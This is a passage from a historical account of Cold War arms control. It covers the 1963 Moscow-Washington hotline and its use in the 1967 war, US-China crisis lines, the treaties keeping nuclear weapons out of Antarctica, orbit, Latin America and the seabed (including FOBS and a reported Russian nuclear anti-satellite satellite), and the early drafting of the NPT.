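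On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. His letter was about 3,000 words long and, according to Maranzani, took more than 12 hours to receive and translate. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or his colleagues had overruled him. That same day a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot.

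A broadcast reached the other capital at once, but it was public, which made it harder for a leader to back down. The leaders used intermediaries for anything they could not say openly. On the evening of 27 October, the President's brother, Robert Kennedy, told Dobrynin that the United States would take its missiles out of Turkey if Moscow kept the promise secret. Khrushchev announced the next day, again on Radio Moscow, that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

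Both governments had already proposed better communications that year, the Americans in April and the Soviets in July, but the Soviet government would not separate the idea from its programme for general disarmament. In December, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the United States suggested a list of measures against accidental war, including the hotline, that the two sides could adopt one at a time.

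### What the memorandum required

The memorandum, printed in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), set up a link between teleprinters (machines that type out text sent from a distance), not the red telephone of popular image. Text let the leaders and their advisers check the exact wording and take time over a reply, and no interpreter had to work on the spot.

The main telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' service messages and served as the backup. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the receiver, so each government gave the other four sets of teleprinter equipment in its own alphabet. The United States paid the rent on the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid it from Helsinki to Moscow, and they shared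 the rent between London and Helsinki.

The encryption had to keep outsiders from reading the messages without revealing either side's secret ciphers to the other. A Norwegian company made the machines for both ends, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). Each machine took its key from punched paper tape. A teleprinter character is a row of five positions, each with a hole (1) or no hole (0). The machine compared each row of the message with the next row of a random key tape, and sent 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. If the message row was 10010 and the key row was 01110, it sent 11100. The receiving machine compared 11100 with its own copy of the key and got 10010 back. As long as the key is random and the operators never reuse a stretch of tape, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the content.

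Each government made the key tapes for the messages it would send and passed copies to the recipient through the recipient's embassy. A stamp on the side of each roll of paper tape guarded against tampering, because nobody could unroll the tape and rewind it tightly enough to line the stamp up again.

The memorandum sets out the main duties in one sentence. Each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of any message from the other, but it did not have to reply.

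The agreement set no limit on weapons and provided for no inspections. A government also had little to gain by breaking it, whereas secret testing might produce a better weapon. Neglecting its teleprinters would mostly have made it harder for its rival to warn or reassure it. Either side could lie over the line, but it could also do so through an embassy. The White House (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward", which seems accurate.

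### The war of June 1967

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963. For nearly four years the two governments used it only to exchange New Year's greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. The first substantive message came on the morning of 5 June 1967, a few hours after Israel attacked Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War. Kosygin wrote that the fighting had to stop and urged Johnson to use his influence with Israel. The Office of the Historian counts 20 messages between the two leaders by 10 June.

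The American operators asked Moscow how to address Kosygin, and Johnson's first hotline message accordingly went to "Comrade Kosygin". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled in a 1968 conversation published by the Office of the Historian that Dobrynin had told him the Soviets wondered whether the President was making fun of them.

American clerks noted when each message left Moscow and when Johnson received it. The table lists the Soviet messages for which the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* and the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* record both times. All times are Washington time.

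| Date | Left Moscow | Reached Johnson | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 6:07 p.m. | 6:15 p.m. | 8 |
| 7 June | 8:18 a.m. | 8:34 a.m. | 16 |
| 8 June | 9:48 a.m. | 10:31 a.m. | 43 |
| 8 June | 12:20 p.m. | 12:30 p.m. | 10 |
| 10 June | 8:48 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. | 17 |
| 10 June | 9:44 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 21 |
| 10 June | 11:31 a.m. | 11:43 a.m. | 12 |

The median is 16 minutes, including a first translation. These messages were much shorter than Khrushchev's letter of October 1962, which explains some of the difference, but the hotline was still far faster.

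The line let Moscow reach the White House in minutes, but it could not make a government decide faster. On the morning of 6 June Johnson asked Kosygin to support a United Nations resolution for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal of forces, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. In the meantime the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, agreed to a ceasefire without withdrawal, which left Israel holding the land it had taken. Moscow and Fedorenko were evidently not coordinating. Thompson thought Johnson would probably have accepted the earlier version.

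The best evidence that the hotline prevented a misunderstanding comes from 8 June 1967, when Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. The Americans did not yet know who the attackers were. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*, the Sixth Fleet ordered two aircraft carriers to launch eight armed attack aircraft with fighter cover. Two days earlier Johnson (1967), in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, had denied Cairo's claim that American carrier aircraft were taking part in the Israeli attacks, and now American aircraft were heading towards Egypt.

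At 11:17 a.m. Johnson wrote to Kosygin that Israel had apparently torpedoed the ship by mistake and that the aircraft were going only to investigate. The message arrived seven minutes later. Within the hour Kosygin replied that he had passed the news to President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the President that this was one reason for having the link. Thompson called it "a very successful use of the hot line" and said it had made a big impression on the Russians.

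The documents in the Jewish Virtual Library collection make the episode look less decisive. Foy Kohler of the State Department had already telephoned the Soviet embassy at 10:15, an hour before the hotline message went out. The fleet's commander had ordered "Recall all strikes" at 10:40, so the danger was already passing. Johnson's assurance was not quite accurate, since the pilots had set out with permission to destroy the attackers if necessary. The hotline got the explanation to Kosygin sooner than an embassy telegram would have, and in the President's name. We can't know whether he would otherwise have mistaken the flight for an American attack, especially since Soviet forces were watching the fleet closely.

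The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria. Kosygin warned that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, which might lead to a clash with the United States and "a grave catastrophe". The message had arrived in the original Russian, so Thompson was able to check that it included the word "military".

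Johnson replied calmly that Israel had promised to stop. But Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* reports that Johnson also approved McNamara's suggestion to turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course to Moscow immediately. Johnson could therefore use the fleet's movement to warn the Soviets and keep threats out of his messages.

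Kosygin wrote back that the Israelis were still advancing on Damascus. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach told the Israeli ambassador that the United States had relayed Israel's assurance that the fighting was over, and that American credibility with the Russians would suffer if this was false. The fighting died down by about noon. American pressure on Israel and Israel's success on the ground probably did more than the messages to end it, but the hotline let Kosygin dispute a false report within minutes.

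### Later use and the upgrade of 1971

The two governments used the line again during the war between India and Pakistan in 1971 and the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. But Dobrynin used the telephone, not the hotline, to read Kissinger Brezhnev's most threatening message of 1973, a warning that the Soviet Union might send troops to Egypt on its own. In December 1979 Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and the invasion went ahead.

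The cable was easy to damage. A Danish bulldozer driver cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up. On 30 September 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits and more terminals in each country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* shows that they also agreed to keep the original circuits running until the new ones worked and both sides were ready to give up the old ones. The satellite link opened in 1978. A 1984 agreement, described in the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement Between the United States of America* (1984), added fax machines so that the leaders could exchange maps and drawings.

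Both sides kept the agreement, partly because neither had much to gain by stopping. Operators tested the line every hour, through the Vietnam War and the worst tensions of the early 1980s, and each government kept paying for its share. In November 2024, with Russia at war in Ukraine, the Kremlin's spokesman said that a secure line between the two presidents still existed but that they were not using it.

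### Calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have emergency lines too, but Chinese officials have repeatedly declined to answer them. In May 1999, about a year after the two presidents got a direct line, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for about a week. In April 2001, after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority.

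In November 2007 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone line. It has not worked much better. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several series of military talks, and American officials said that Chinese commanders were not returning their calls. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recounts that the Chinese military then refused a hotline call from the Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin. China's defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Senior officers did not speak again until December 2023, after the two presidents had met.

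The equipment worked, but refusing a call is a way for China to show anger, and its officers may be unable to say anything until the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position. Chinese strategists also suspect that a reliable emergency line would make American commanders feel safer about sending ships and aircraft close to China, when Beijing would prefer them to stay away. Khrushchev had similar reasons to value secrecy about his missiles, but he could accept the hotline because it revealed nothing about them and because he had recently needed one during the Cuban missile crisis.

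### Did the hotline make war less likely?

The hotline was an early example of what diplomats later called a confidence-building measure. War on the Rocks (2026) defines these as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other and helping them communicate. The 1963 memorandum was more binding than this, because it contained obligations. Later examples include the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two governments agreed to set up in 1987.

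Such measures can help because a government can misread an accident or a military exercise as an attack, and a quick explanation might stop it from responding. They can help even when the two sides distrust each other, because neither wants a war by mistake. The hotline also cost very little compared with nuclear forces, so it was worth the money if it reduced the risk of nuclear war even slightly.

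It is much harder to show that the hotline did reduce the risk, because accidental nuclear war is rare enough that its absence is weak evidence. Suppose the yearly chance of such a war was 1 in 200 without a hotline and half that with one. The chance of getting through 60 years without one would be 74 per cent in the first case and 86 per cent in the second. Halving the risk would be a very large effect, yet someone who began with even odds that the hotline did so should, after 60 years without such a war, put the probability at only about 54 per cent.

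Individual crises do not settle the matter either, because leaders tend to use a hotline when they already want to avoid a war, and a peaceful outcome may owe more to that wish than to the line. Kennedy and Khrushchev resolved the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 without one, though with more guesswork than either wanted. Faster communication could even do harm if it pushed a leader to answer before thinking, which is another reason to use text rather than a telephone.

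Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon when relations worsen. War on the Rocks gives the example of the Vienna Document, under which European states exchange information about their armed forces. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop supplying information about its own forces.

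## Treaties keeping nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, space, Latin America and the seabed

Four agreements of the period banned nuclear weapons from places where governments kept few or none: Antarctica (1959), outer space (1967), Latin America (1967) and the seabed (1971). The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* uses the term "nonarmament" for such treaties because their main purpose is to keep weapons out rather than to remove them.

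### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In February 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims, and each reserved the right to make its own. Twelve countries ran research stations in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and in May 1958 Eisenhower invited the other eleven to negotiate a treaty. All twelve signed it in Washington on 1 December 1959.

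The main bargain in the Antarctic Treaty was about territory. Under Article IV, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a territorial claim, so building a military outpost brings no legal advantage. Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapon tests, although armed forces may supply research stations. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. The United States would have allowed peaceful explosions, but Argentina, which was closest to any potential fallout, pressed for a full ban. Reactors remained legal, and the US Navy ran one at McMurdo Station from 1962 to 1972. It later shipped thousands of tonnes of contaminated soil and rock to the United States.

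Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty provides the strongest inspection right in any of the four treaties. Each of the twelve original parties, and any later party that does substantial research in Antarctica, may appoint observers with "complete freedom of access at any time" to every station, and to ships and aircraft where they load and unload. The number of inspections is unlimited, and the inspected country cannot refuse one. The Soviet Union, which had no missiles to hide in Antarctica, accepted this a few months before it offered only three inspections a year on its own territory.

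New Zealand, Australia, Britain and the United States carried out the first inspections in the southern summer of 1963–64, and American observers visited the Soviet stations at Mirny and Vostok. Governments have since made several dozen more inspection tours. Inspectors have reported no nuclear explosions or hidden weapons, and their reports are mostly about fuel leaks, rubbish, safety and stations they found empty. The tours are expensive, and inspectors often have to ask the host country for help with transport, so surprise inspections are rarer than the treaty allows. Satellite ground stations are harder to assess today because they can serve both scientists and armed forces, and an inspector who looks at the antenna may not be able to tell who uses the data.

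### Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty

In October 1963 the United Nations General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution calling on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, the Soviet government agreed only on condition that nobody would inspect its payloads before launch. In May 1966 President Johnson called for a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The United States and the Soviet Union both hoped to reach the Moon within a few years, and their negotiators settled the text by December. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and came into force on 10 October.

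Under Article IV the parties promise "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. They also promise not to install such weapons on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. The article also bans military bases, manoeuvres and tests of any weapon on the Moon. These further bans do not apply in orbit, so reconnaissance satellites and even conventional weapons are legal there.

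The Outer Space Treaty also does not restrict ballistic missiles, which pass through space but do not enter orbit. A missile aimed at a target 10,000 kilometres away needs a speed of about 7.2 kilometres a second. It climbs to about 1,300 kilometres and falls back to Earth. An object about 160 kilometres up needs a speed of about 7.8 kilometres a second to stay in orbit, and it circles the Earth in about 88 minutes.

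American negotiators wanted every installation on the Moon to be open to inspection, as in Antarctica. Soviet negotiators would accept only reciprocal visits arranged in advance, and the Americans agreed because they thought any attempt to avoid a visit would be obvious. Neither government proposed inspecting satellites in orbit. American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if such inspections became a requirement, probably because inspectors would have wanted to see American spy satellites.

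The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty but warned in 1966 that the United States could not tell whether a satellite was carrying a nuclear weapon. Defense officials agreed that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. When officials considered sending astronauts to inspect a satellite, NASA pointed out that it might be booby-trapped. The administration replied that a single weapon in orbit "would not upset the [strategic] balance", and that a force large enough to matter would be extremely difficult to hide.

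### The fractional orbital bombardment system

The wording was first tested within a month. On 3 November 1967, McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a "fractional orbital bombardment system", or FOBS (McNamara 1967, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*). A FOBS missile puts a warhead into an orbit about 100 miles high. Before the warhead completes a full orbit, a rocket engine slows it so that it drops out of orbit about three minutes and 500 miles from its target.

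In a low orbit, the warhead could pass under some American early-warning radars, and it could approach from the south, where there were few. The flight could also be up to ten minutes shorter than a normal missile's. But the extra speed took more fuel, so the warhead had to be smaller, at one to three megatons, and the longer path made it much less accurate. McNamara thought the likely targets were the roughly 40 American bomber bases, because bombers, unlike cities, can escape if they get enough warning. He said that new over-the-horizon radars, which had been operational for less than 60 days, would restore about 15 minutes of warning. Hughes had informed the Secretary of State of the tests in August, in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)* (1967), when the United States had no means of detecting such an attack.

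A reporter asked whether the system broke the new treaty. McNamara replied that the Soviets had agreed not to place warheads "in full orbit", and that the system used only a fractional one. The next day Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the president's space council, objected in a memo now filed with the transcript. He wrote that Article IV does not mention a full orbit, and that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth. He agreed that a test without a warhead was legal.

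Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, also thought the absence of a warhead was the main point. But he read the article as aimed at weapons stationed overhead in peacetime as a threat, not missiles that would fly only in war. McNamara's distinction made him uneasy because the Soviet vehicle clearly could make several orbits if its controllers wanted, and the United States might then have to call the flight a violation without any evidence of a warhead. He suggested playing the point down. Two days later the State Department went further than McNamara and told its embassies that even a test with a live warhead would be legal if the warhead did not complete an orbit.

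Welsh was right about the physics. Keeny's reading fits the purpose of the article better, but the American government did not need to choose between them, because the Soviet tests carried no nuclear weapons and the treaty does not ban development. The government also said that an armed flight would be legal, and so gave up an argument it might have wanted later. A West German official asked American diplomats why Washington had announced that there was no violation. The Space Review attributes the announcement to the Johnson administration's need for Soviet cooperation to finish the NPT, which is plausible given the dates.

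The Soviet Union first deployed the missile in 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*, and eventually had 18 launchers. American satellites that could detect a missile's exhaust soon removed most of the surprise. In 1979 the two governments banned "fractional orbital missiles" by name in the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which suggests that neither thought Article IV already covered them. The United States never ratified SALT II, but the Soviet Union had retired the missile by 1983. The United States kept its reading of Article IV. When President Vladimir Putin presented a new missile in 2018, Sarmat, that could attack over the South Pole, the State Department did not accuse Russia of breaching the Outer Space Treaty.

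### The alleged Russian nuclear anti-satellite weapon

In February 2024 American officials alleged that Russia was developing a satellite armed with a nuclear weapon to destroy other satellites. Putin denied intending to put a nuclear weapon in space. An American test in July 1962 had already shown the danger, when a 1.4-megaton explosion 400 kilometres above the Pacific filled nearby orbits with radiation and disabled several of the few satellites then flying.

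The United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution affirming the duty to comply with the Outer Space Treaty, including its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. On 24 April 2024 thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it (Kuramitsu, *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*, 2024). Russia called the draft politicised and said it should have banned all types of weapons in space. American officials replied that a government with no plans to put nuclear weapons in orbit would not have used its veto (SpacePolicyOnline, *Russia Vetoes U.N. Security Council Resolution on Nuclear Weapons in Space*, 2024). The veto suggests such plans but does not prove them, since Russia has long wanted a wider ban and had little wish to help an American diplomatic campaign. Russia's obligations under the treaty did not change.

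American suspicion has centred on Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022. Origo's *Már decemberben atomfegyvert juttathat Oroszország a világűrbe* (2026) reports that Russia says the satellite tests equipment under heavy radiation, while the United States thinks it may be connected with the weapon. Even if the Americans are right, a test satellite without a warhead is legal under the reasoning the United States used in 1967.

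On 23 November 2026, German news organisations reported Western intelligence warnings about an armed Russian satellite called Sputnik-S. Russia had supposedly kept it fully built near Moscow for several years and could launch it within 60 days. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, noted that the reports variously said that Russia could launch the satellite, planned to launch it and apparently planned to launch it. He could not tell from them how likely the analysts thought a launch was, or how confident they were. The Kremlin's spokesman dismissed the story, and the Russian embassy in Berlin said the country's space programme was peaceful and met its obligations. On 1 December, NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, called the reports deeply worrying and said that a nuclear weapon in orbit would breach Article IV, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Nato er dybt bekymret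 for russisk atomvåben i rummet* (2026). By then there was no public evidence that Russia had launched one.

Such a satellite would clearly violate the treaty, because it would stay in orbit for months or years. Exploding it would also violate the PTBT. Russia could lawfully leave the Outer Space Treaty, but only with a year's notice. A more awkward problem is that the American calculation of 1966, that one hidden bomb would make no difference, does not hold for attacks on satellites. It was reasonable when the worry was an attack on cities that missiles could already destroy. The US Defense Intelligence Agency warned in its 2026 report, as summarised in UA.News' *US intelligence says Russia is developing a satellite for nuclear weapons*, that such a weapon could quickly disable or degrade thousands of satellites.

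### Latin America and the Treaty of Tlatelolco

The Cuban missile crisis showed Latin American governments that another country's nuclear weapons could make their region a target. Brazil proposed a nuclear-free zone in 1962, and the Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations. The governments opened the treaty for signature on 14 February 1967 in Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City. It bans the testing, use, manufacture, acquisition and deployment of nuclear weapons in the parties' territories, whoever owns the weapons.

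The United States was not a party, but the zone was of little use without its cooperation. The official history of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes how the United States kept Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands out of the zone. Puerto Rico mattered because American forces had nuclear weapons there. The United States was willing to include the Panama Canal Zone if its ships and aircraft could still carry nuclear weapons through, and Guantánamo Bay if Cuba joined. It blocked Venezuela's attempt to ban the transit of nuclear weapons, and the final text does not mention transit. The Latin American commission that drafted the treaty explained that each state could decide whether to allow it.

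Brazil insisted on the right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions. Article 18 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco permits them, but only if they comply with Article 5, which defines a nuclear weapon as a device that releases nuclear energy uncontrollably and has characteristics suited to war. The United States declared that every existing nuclear explosive met this definition, so on its reading Article 18 would permit no explosions until someone invented a device that did not. Brazil and Argentina held that the article already permitted them. The text never resolved the disagreement, which allowed each government to sign on the basis of its own interpretation.

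The treaty set up an agency, OPANAL, in Mexico City. Parties report to it twice a year that nothing prohibited has happened on their territory, and they must accept IAEA safeguards. At first OPANAL could arrange special inspections, but a 1992 amendment gave that job to the IAEA.

Two protocols bind outside powers. Under Protocol I, the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands apply the ban to territories they control inside the zone. Under Protocol II, the five recognised nuclear powers promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. The American government was unwilling to put a legal promise of this kind in the NPT. All five powers had ratified Protocol II by 1979, and France became the last of the four countries to ratify Protocol I in 1992.

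Mexico wanted the treaty to take effect for each country that accepted it. Brazil wanted to wait until every Latin American state, and every outside power concerned, had ratified. They compromised by letting each country waive these conditions. Most did, but Brazil ratified in 1968 without the waiver, so its obligations did not take effect. Argentina signed but did not ratify. Both countries had uranium enrichment programmes outside international inspection, and neither wanted to give up the option of a bomb while the other kept it. Civilian governments in the two countries set up mutual inspections in 1991, and the treaty came into force for both in 1994. Cuba refused for longer, citing American hostility and the base at Guantánamo. It ratified in 2002, the last of the 33 member states to do so.

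### British nuclear weapons and the Falklands War

Britain had ratified both protocols in 1969, so it had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the Falkland Islands. When Argentina invaded the islands in April 1982, some of the British ships that sailed to retake them were already carrying nuclear depth bombs (anti-submarine weapons). The Ministry of Defence admitted this only in December 2003. It maintained that no ship carrying the weapons had entered the territorial waters of the Falklands or any South American country, and that it had moved them between ships to prevent this. President Néstor Kirchner of Argentina demanded an apology. According to a file that came to light in 2022, the ships had carried 31 of the weapons.

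If the ministry's account is accurate, Britain probably did not break either protocol. The treaty provides for a much larger zone reaching far out into the Atlantic, but that zone was to take effect only after everyone had ratified, and Argentina had not done so by 1982. Argentina also complained about Britain's nuclear-powered submarines, one of which sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, but the treaty's ban expressly excludes propulsion. The conclusion that Britain complied depends entirely on British records of where the ships were, because neither OPANAL nor the IAEA could check a warship at sea.

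### The seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the ocean floor should belong to all mankind and that states should use it only for peaceful purposes. Both superpowers could imagine missiles in fixed launchers on the seabed, hidden from satellites. In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning all military uses of the seabed. The United States wanted to ban only weapons of mass destruction, because its navy had laid underwater microphones there to track Soviet submarines. The final treaty followed the American approach, but the ban began 12 miles from the coast, as the Soviet Union wanted, instead of the three miles the United States had proposed.

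The seabed treaty opened for signature in February 1971. The parties may not place nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast, or build structures there designed to launch, test or store them. A coastal state may still do so within its own 12-mile zone. Submarines are exempt even when they rest on the bottom.

Any party may observe another's activities on the seabed as long as it does not interfere with them. If it remains suspicious, it can ask for consultations, then for a joint inspection, and finally take the matter to the Security Council. In practice only a few navies can use this right, and even they struggle. The US Navy needed about five months in 1968 to find the wreck of its own submarine *Scorpion*. The parties reviewed the treaty at conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989, and no government reported a violation. This record is consistent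 both with full compliance and with a well-hidden weapon.

### Did anyone want the banned weapons?

Critics often say that the parties kept these treaties because they had banned only what nobody wanted. The table shows how much each ban still allowed.

| Area | What the parties gave up | What they could still have |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | Bases, weapon tests and nuclear explosions | Research stations supplied by armed forces |
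| Space | Nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon | Ballistic missiles and military satellites |
| Latin America | Nuclear weapons on their territory | Foreign nuclear weapons in transit, if the state allowed it |
| Seabed | Fixed launchers and stores beyond 12 miles | Missile submarines |

The criticism is strongest for the seabed, because a submarine carries the same missiles as a fixed launcher and can move if the enemy finds it. The criticism also applies, less strongly, to space, because a bomb in orbit is less accurate than a missile in a silo and easier to attack. McNamara said that the United States had studied a fractional orbital system years earlier and decided it did not need one.

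But some people did want some of these weapons. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs tried to keep the United Nations resolution from ruling out nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit. When the New York Times reported in June 1967 that the Pentagon was planning such a system, the State Department concluded internally that it would violate the new treaty. The United States did not build the system, though cost and technical difficulties might have prevented it anyway. The Soviet Union did deploy an orbital weapon, and the United States read the treaty's wording as not prohibiting it. Argentina and Brazil wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, and they stayed outside the Tlatelolco obligations until they changed their minds. The treaty seems to have formalised that decision more than it caused it, although it gave each country a ready-made way to bind the other.

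The usual reply to the critics is that the best time to ban a weapon is before anyone has it, when no armed service has budgets or careers tied to it and no government has to give up a lead. A limit of zero is also simpler to enforce than a ceiling, because one confirmed weapon is a violation and nobody has to count the rest. The talks support the case for early bans. The space treaty took about seven months from Johnson's proposal to an agreed text, while more than four years of talks on underground testing had failed, when both sides were already testing underground or preparing to.

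Drafters who ban a weapon early have to guess what it will look like. In 1967 they pictured bombs orbiting overhead to threaten cities. The rule they wrote covers such bombs well, but it deals badly with weapons that complete only part of an orbit. It also covers nuclear anti-satellite weapons in orbit, but there is no way to check compliance. A weapon nobody wants can also become attractive later. There were few satellites to attack in 1967, but Russia's rivals now depend on thousands. If the German reports are right, Russia has kept a finished weapon on the ground for several years. The treaty may be one reason Russia hasn't launched it, and the damage the explosion would do to Russian and Chinese satellites may be another.

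## Negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT was meant to stop more governments from acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas the treaties on Antarctica, space, Latin America and the seabed kept the weapons out of particular places. Some of the governments it was aimed at were rich and technically capable, and had not decided whether they wanted nuclear weapons.

Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, first proposed a non-proliferation agreement at the United Nations in 1958. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously passed an Irish resolution calling for a treaty. Under it, the nuclear powers would promise not to give up control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them, and other states would promise not to make the weapons or acquire control of them. The resolution did not define "control", which helps to explain the unanimous vote. The United States already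 kept nuclear weapons with its allies and considered them under American control. Negotiators took more than six years to settle what the word would mean in practice.

### The multilateral force

In December 1957 the NATO governments agreed to store American nuclear warheads in Europe. The warheads would stay in American custody unless the President released them in a war (Alberque 2017, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*). Allied forces would then deliver many of them with their own aircraft, missiles and artillery. Basing weapons with allies whose forces train to deliver them is called nuclear sharing. By 1960 the United States had thousands of warheads in Europe.

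The arrangement gave the allies weapons to deliver but little say in when to use them. American officials worried that West Germany would want its own bomb, as France had. In December 1960 they told NATO they planned a multilateral force (MLF), a nuclear force that several allies would own and operate together. By 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships with 200 Polaris missiles and crews of mixed nationality. The United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles.

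Soviet leaders doubted that the American veto would last. In April 1963 Ambassador Dobrynin did not object to NATO's existing arrangements, but he predicted that West Germany would first try to replace unanimous decisions with majority voting, which would end the veto. That October Khrushchev told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose nuclear sharing if a treaty constrained West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, protested and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces by name. A few weeks later Gromyko told Kennedy that the Soviet Union would sign a treaty if the United States dropped the MLF.

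Khrushchev's colleagues removed him on 14 October 1964, and China exploded its first nuclear bomb two days later. The test made governments more afraid that India and Japan would follow. It also made a treaty with Washington awkward for the Soviet leaders, because China could present it as collusion against China. By 1966 the Soviet foreign ministry had decided that the treaty was worth that risk. The ministry warned the party leadership that ten countries might soon start making nuclear weapons, according to the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999). Its list included India, Japan, Israel and West Germany, which it considered the most dangerous.

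Meanwhile, the MLF was failing within NATO. France opposed it, and Britain proposed a rival Atlantic nuclear force that Johnson thought unworkable. In December 1964 he ordered his officials to stop pressing the allies to agree, and leaked the order to a newspaper so that Moscow and the MLF's supporters in the State Department would notice. McNamara offered the allies a committee to discuss nuclear plans instead. Officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of shared ships and missiles.

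### Drafting Articles I and II

The United States presented its first draft treaty in August 1965 at the disarmament conference in Geneva, where it and the Soviet Union were co-chairmen. The draft barred transfers of weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state. An allied fleet would not be under national control, so the MLF could still go ahead. A month later, the Soviet draft denied non-nuclear states "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, thought this wording would also outlaw NATO's existing arrangements, but suggested that Moscow might drop it if Washington gave up the MLF.

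In July 1966 Adrian Fisher, the deputy head of the American arms control agency, tried out a simpler text on the Soviet representative in Geneva, Aleksei Roshchin. It banned transfers to any non-nuclear state but did not mention groups of states. If Roshchin asked about this, Fisher was to say only that he was looking for simple wording. Roshchin noticed the omission and said the text could not serve as a basis for negotiation. At the end of August Fisher's superior, William Foster, advised Rusk that no treaty was possible unless it covered transfers through a group.

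Rusk and Gromyko met in New York on 22 and 24 September and set up a small working group, which usually met in Foster's room at the Waldorf-Astoria. The group's first draft would have banned the transfer of weapons to non-nuclear states, whether they received them individually or together with other members of an alliance. Johnson discussed the draft with his advisers at Camp David on 1 and 2 October and rejected it. He was willing to promise that the United States would not transfer weapons, but he did not want to split NATO or rule out every future allied arrangement.

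The State Department's legal adviser, Leonard Meeker, then found a wording that did not mention alliances. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. A recipient could be a state, an alliance or a jointly owned fleet, so the article ruled out the MLF without naming it. A nuclear-weapon state also promises not to help a non-nuclear state make or acquire the weapons. In Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, or to seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", which the United States suggested including.

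| Draft | Multilateral force with an American veto | Existing nuclear sharing |
|---|---|---|
| American, August 1965 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Soviet, September 1965 | Banned | Banned, on Keeny's reading |
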